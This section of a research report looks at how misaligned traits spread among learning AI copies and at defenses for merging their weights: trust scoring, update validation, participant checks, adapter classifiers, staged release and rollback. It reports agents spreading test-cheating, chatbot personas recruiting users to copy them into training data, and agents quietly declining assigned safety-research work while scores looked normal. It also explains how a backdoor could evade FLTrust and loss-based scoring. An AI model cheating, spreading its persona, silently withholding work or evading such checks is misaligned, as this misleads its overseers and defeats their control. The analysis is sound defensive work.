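#### Bad habits may spread first

The same commenter expects careless work and cheating to spread long before any ambitious goal does, because training already produces those faults. Vaid's results support this. Cheating could spread without any agent trying to recruit others, as long as a record showed agents a teammate's cheat. Newsroom America reports that in networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over successive rounds after the researcher planted one violation.

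Models differed greatly here too. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat, and warnings from agents that followed the rules limited the spread. In the toy model, a habit like this has a lower $k$ than a goal whose holders promote it, but copies might adopt it far more readily. Step 2 of Mallen's argument then understates the risk from ordinary bad habits, since they can spread even when copies have no reason to spread them.

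#### A copy may not control its own learning

Mallen adds in a footnote that a copy has no obvious way to write a message to its successors if a developer updates the weights using people's ratings of the model's work, because people then decide which behavior to reinforce. The copy would have to be gaming its training already, perhaps together with other copies, and even then it might not be able to pass on anything as specific as a plan.

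Mallen answers that developers may want copies to remember things and may train them directly on records of their work, so a copy could write part of its own training data. This is plausible, but it gives the copy much less control than a shared notebook would, and averaging would dilute whatever only one copy had trained on. For systems that share knowledge only by averaging weights, these limits seem to be the best objection to his argument.

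### Spread that people have observed

When Mallen wrote the first post, he called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. In the best-documented cases, personas spread through human users. Adele Lopez searched hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, and described the pattern in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025). Users, mostly of ChatGPT 4o, reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a persona with a mystical interest in spirals, consciousness and AI rights. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden increase that April.

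These personas often got their users to help reproduce them. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chats, and "spores", files that could restore a particular persona later or in another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half worked. Users also published long manifestos, many explicitly meant to get into the training data of future models. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that about 30% of cases led to a project of this kind.

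This doesn't show how common such personas are among ChatGPT users, because Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern. A commenter suggests that many of the users believed they were helping sentient beings in trouble, which would make this more a case of misguided kindness than of parasitism.

Mallen also gives the example of xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a period often called itself MechaHitler on X. He thinks the trait spread through what Grok's instances had written online.

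At least one value seems to have spread between agents without users carrying it. A group of agents doing legitimate safety research was searching for new ways to bring out misaligned behavior. One agent became uncomfortable with the task, decided only to polish existing methods, and recorded this in a shared notebook. Several later agents did the same. The automated scores looked normal, and it took three days for someone to notice the slow progress and read the notebook. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) appears to list this episode under "Refusing To Find Innovative Misalignment Techniques".

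The notebook was about as easy a case to detect as a developer could hope for, since the agent wrote its decision in plain language and didn't try to hide it. Nobody seems to have observed a copy deliberately spreading a goal through averaged weights, but that is only weak evidence that it can't happen, because the assistants most people use don't learn by averaging weights.

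## Checking updates and merged models by what they do

If most copies have drifted in the same direction, Krum and the median accept the drift, because they compare the updates only with one another. A developer can instead check the updates against something trusted, such as a clean dataset, a collection of known harmful updates, or an earlier model that passed its tests. These checks can work even when most copies are bad, but they catch only the kinds of harm that the trusted material covers.

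### A reference update from clean data

FLTrust, one of the defenses in the FLPoison benchmark, gives the server a small clean dataset. In each round, the server trains on this data just as a copy would, which produces a reference update $\Delta_0$. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the server then gives each copy a trust score:

$$S_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle \Delta_i, \Delta_0 \rangle}{\|\Delta_i\|\,\|\Delta_0\|}\right)$$

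The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the copy's update and the reference. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server rescales every update to the length of the reference and averages them in proportion to their scores:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j S_j} \sum_i S_i\, \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\, \Delta_i$$

Suppose a model has two weights, the reference update is (3, 4), and four copies send updates:

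| Copy's update | Cosine | Trust score | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| (0, 50) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0, 5) |
| (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 | ignored |
| (−30, −40) | −1 | 0 | ignored |

The result is about (2.2, 3.9). An attacker gains nothing by sending a huge update. If nine out of ten copies sent (−30, −40), the server would ignore all nine. Zhang and colleagues compare 17 defenses, and FLTrust is the only one for which they list no limit on the number of malicious copies.

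The update (−4, 3) could have come from an honest copy that learned something the clean data doesn't cover. FLTrust discards that update, so FLTrust is no better than Krum at keeping what only a few copies have learned.

An attacker can also exploit the scores. In a model with millions of weights, updates from different data may be nearly at right angles. Suppose the updates from nine honest copies each have a cosine of 0.1 with the reference. An attacker who can guess the reference direction, perhaps by training on similar public data, sends an update with a cosine of 0.9 and uses the part at right angles to the reference for a backdoor. This update scores as much as the nine honest ones together, so it gets half the weight in the average. The backdoor part then moves the model by about 0.22 times the length of the reference. If the server had rescaled the ten updates to the reference's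 length and averaged them equally, the attacker could have moved the model by at most 0.1 times that length.

### Scoring updates by their effect

A server can also try an update on the model and measure whether the model improves. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, introduced a system called Gauntlet that does this for training runs open to anyone. Participants, called peers, earn cryptocurrency for useful updates. A computer called a validator scores them as follows:

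1. It takes a random batch $D$ of training text and measures the shared model's loss with and without a small step $\beta$ along the peer's update. The score is $L(w_t; D) - L(w_t + \beta\Delta_i; D)$, which is positive if the update helps.
2. It repeats the test on text that it had assigned to that peer. A peer that did the work should improve the model more on this text than on random text. One that copied another peer's update should not.
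3. It ranks the peers it tested and adjusts a long-running rating for each, because raw scores vary a lot from round to round but the ranking is fairly steady.
4. It runs quick checks on many more peers, such as whether the update arrived on time and whether the peer's weights match its own. Each failure multiplies part of the peer's score by 0.75, so five failures in a row remove about three quarters of it.
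5. It combines these results and selects the top peers, whose updates go into the merge.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with enough hardware, normally at least eight high-end Nvidia GPUs, could join without approval, and at least 70 different peers contributed over the run. Open participation didn't ruin the finished model, which scored 67.1% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, against 65.6% for Meta's older Llama-2-70B.

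On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round and Gauntlet selected 16.9. The other 7.5 were not necessarily malicious, because the organizers capped the merge at 20 updates and kept spare peers ready to replace any that dropped out. Even if every update had been perfect, the cap would have excluded at least 4.4 per round on average. The paper also mentions failed checks, poor updates and suspected copying, but doesn't count them separately.

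Gauntlet doesn't test every update before accepting it, either. In an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the validator could test five peers per round but merged updates from 15, so it accepted most updates based on the peer's past record. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a peer could send one bad update before its rating falls. To limit the damage, they rescaled all updates to the same length in that run and scaled them relative to the median length in the Covenant run.

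They also acknowledge that the scoring might not detect some malicious behavior. This seems the more serious gap for a language model, since the score measures only how well the model predicts text. A peer could train honestly on its assigned text and add a backdoor with a rare trigger, and its update would still lower the loss on both batches. The score could also miss a change in the model's goals, because an assistant that has learned to mislead customers may predict the next word of a web page as well as ever. Lidin and colleagues simulated a peer that trained on twice as much data and one that had fallen three steps behind, but not one that sent a poisoned update.

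A validator could add behavioral tests, such as whether the model still refuses harmful requests after a step along the update. Generating and judging answers would take more work than measuring loss, and the developer would have to decide which behaviors to test.

### Checking the participant

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes an open training system that does most of its checking before a machine joins. A central service called the Authorizer can check whether the machine is powerful enough, whether it runs an unmodified copy of the training software, whether other machines can reach it, and whether its owner has logged in with an identity the operator can ban. Admitted machines receive credentials that expire quickly, so the operator can remove a machine by refusing to renew its credentials.

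The system trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days, with 330 contributor machines taking part at various times. It refused 99.98% of 3.33 million requests to join, mostly for lack of space rather than because of strict screening. 89% of the refusals occurred because all 60 or so places were taken, and 10.5% because the request was malformed. Modified or outdated software, unreachable machines and invalid access tokens together caused under 0.5%. The requests came from only 612 internet addresses, 208 of which eventually got in.

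The software check is useful because it forces an attacker to run the official program instead of writing an update directly. But the attacker still owns the machine and may find a way around the check, after which there are few other defenses. The averaging step drops machines that respond too slowly, but it doesn't test whether the weights it receives are harmful. Monitoring can alert the operators to exploding gradients or a rising loss, but a careful attacker would avoid causing either.

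Gauntlet and Agora therefore have nearly opposite weaknesses. Gauntlet lets peers change their software and tests the results, while Agora checks the software and mostly accepts what it produces. A developer could use both, but neither would detect an approved copy whose goals had drifted while its predictions stayed good.

### A classifier for harmful adapters

The classifier in Safe-FedLLM, which reads adapter weights, looks for a particular kind of harm. Tao and colleagues tested it with 20% to 50% of clients malicious. This table gives the rule-based safety scores for Llama3.1-8B with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, where higher is better and the score without an attack was 90.8:

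| Malicious clients | Plain averaging | Classifier on the ordinary adapter | Classifier on a second adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60.8 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| 30% | 51.7 | 84.4 | 91.9 |
| 40% | 43.3 | 83.7 | 91.7 |
| 50% | 45.8 | 91.4 | 94.0 |

The classifier worked even when half the clients were malicious, a level at which rules that assume an honest majority offer no guarantee. If nearly all the clients in a round look suspicious, the server skips the merge and keeps the old weights. The results were weaker with WildChat under the stricter MD-Judge score. With half the clients malicious, the second-adapter version scored 41.5, compared with 53.9 without an attack and 5.0 under plain averaging.

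False alarms could be a bigger problem in a real system than in these tests. A third version, which checks each step of local training, caught 97% of the harmful updates in the 20% test but also flagged 15% of the harmless ones, so about a third of its flags were wrong. If only 1% of updates were harmful and these rates stayed the same, about 94% of its flags would be wrong. The second-adapter version avoids this problem only if clients train that adapter honestly.

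The versions that read the ordinary adapter also get less precise over time, because the shared model changes and the updates change with it. Tao and colleagues deal with this by freezing each client's weight in the merge after the first 20 of 100 rounds. A client that starts behaving badly after round 20 would keep the weight it earned by behaving well. Freezing weights this early is poorly suited to goal drift, which may take many rounds to appear.

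### What secure aggregation hides

FLTrust, Gauntlet and the classifier all need to read individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. To see how, suppose one copy's update for a weight is +0.2 and another's is −4.4. The two copies agree on a random number, say 7.3, without revealing it to the server. The first adds it and sends 7.5, and the second subtracts it and sends −11.7. The server adds these and gets the correct total, −4.2, but can't work out that one copy's update was −4.4. In a full protocol, each copy does this with many others.

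This protects people's privacy, because an update can reveal a lot about the data behind it, but it also protects an attacker. Covenant avoided the conflict by having peers post their updates where every participant could read them. That was fine because they were training on public web text, but a phone keyboard that learns from private messages can't do this.

One compromise would be to split the copies into groups and hide updates only within each group. With 1,000 phones in 50 groups of 20, the server could test the 50 group totals and discard any bad ones. Each discarded total would take up to 19 honest updates with it, and each person's data would be hidden among 20 people instead of 1,000. Smaller groups would make attacks easier to find but give less privacy.

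The server can always test the merged model, since this doesn't require access to individual updates. But merging makes some harm harder to detect. In Zhou and Rodolà's experiment, testing the misaligned adapter alone would have revealed serious problems, while testing an equal mix of that adapter and a benign one might have revealed nothing.

### Testing the merged model before release

A developer who tests the merged model before sending it out, as Cursor does with each new version of Composer, can withhold it or repair it with safety training. The tests need to cover the copies' particular jobs as well as general questions, because merging can remove broad misalignment but leave harmful behavior on narrow tasks.

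Comparing each model only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 95% of 500 test questions. The standard error of that score is about one percentage point, so a true fall of half a point could easily be mistaken for chance. After ten such rounds, the model would be five points worse without having clearly failed a test. The developer should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed one that has passed a thorough audit.

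No set of test questions can rule out a backdoor. If the trigger is one ordinary word, such as "Firstly", a developer could try all 50,000 words in a large vocabulary. If it is two words in a particular order, there are 2.5 billion pairs, and the developer would also have to ask the kind of question on which the backdoor acts. Testing can also miss harmless changes that no one expects. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) mentions a model that began talking about goblins more often after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality, a change few developers would have thought to test for.

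#### Sending it to a few copies first

Real use covers many situations that test writers don't think of. A developer could send the merged model to ten copies out of 1,000, watch them for a while, and compare them with the copies still running the old version. If the new model did something terrible, this would at least limit the harm to ten copies.

The trial needs to be long enough to reveal rare behavior. Suppose the model does something dangerous once in 100,000 requests. If the ten copies handle 10,000 requests in total, the chance of seeing it at least once is under 10%. They would need about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance, and someone would still have to recognize the behavior as dangerous. A longer trial doesn't help against an attacker who waits until the full release to use the trigger.

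The trial may also make the copies' updates harder to average. If all the copies keep learning during the trial, the ten start from the new weights and the other 990 from the old ones, so their updates no longer share a starting point. The developer could stop all the copies from learning until the trial ends, but this would slow down the whole system.

#### Keeping a model to return to

If something goes wrong after release, the developer can restore an earlier checkpoint, a saved version of the weights. Agora saved one every 500 steps, or about every eight hours. Restoring the latest checkpoint would lose at most about eight hours of training, but that checkpoint might already contain the problem. A slow drift could have started weeks earlier, so the developer needs to keep at least one older checkpoint that has passed a full audit. Restoring the older one loses everything the copies have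 learned since it was saved, unless they can learn it again safely.

Besides restoring the shared weights, the developer has to restore or clear the server momentum, which can carry a bad update into later rounds. In the Covenant run, each peer sent only 64 of every 4,096 values in its update and saved the rest to add to later updates. If the bad copy's saved values survived the rollback, that copy would keep sending parts of the same change. The developer would also need to check any notes that copies wrote while running the bad model.

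### How long a test result stays valid

A test measures a model as it was when tested. This works well for a model with fixed weights, but a model that learns every day soon differs from the version tested. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that developers would ideally test such a system after every change, which isn't feasible when it changes often and differently for each user.

Synchronization makes testing more manageable, because a developer can check one shared model per round rather than thousands of separate ones. But the copies still change between rounds, and the more they learn before each merge, the less the last test's results apply to them.

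Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying how a system is likely to change as well as its current state. Before release, the developer would run it through long simulations of work, some with ordinary users and some with attackers, pausing its learning at regular intervals to test it. The developer could then use the results to train a monitor that predicts how a deployed copy will change, given its current state and upcoming experience.

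This might not work, for reasons the paper takes from the study of dynamical systems. Tiny differences in what two copies experience could grow until the copies behave completely differently, as happens with weather forecasts. A system might also have several stable patterns of behavior, and the simulations might reach only the good ones. Even many good runs can't prove that a system will never go wrong, although a single bad run proves that it can. The system might also behave differently if it recognizes the simulation as a test.

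They therefore recommend designing systems that are easier to predict. One option is to stop a system from accumulating more experience than its developer can reliably forecast. Another is a circuit breaker that pauses or reverses learning when a monitor can no longer predict what the system will do. For synchronized copies, a developer could limit the number of rounds between full audits. At the limit, the copies would keep working but stop learning until someone tested the shared model again.
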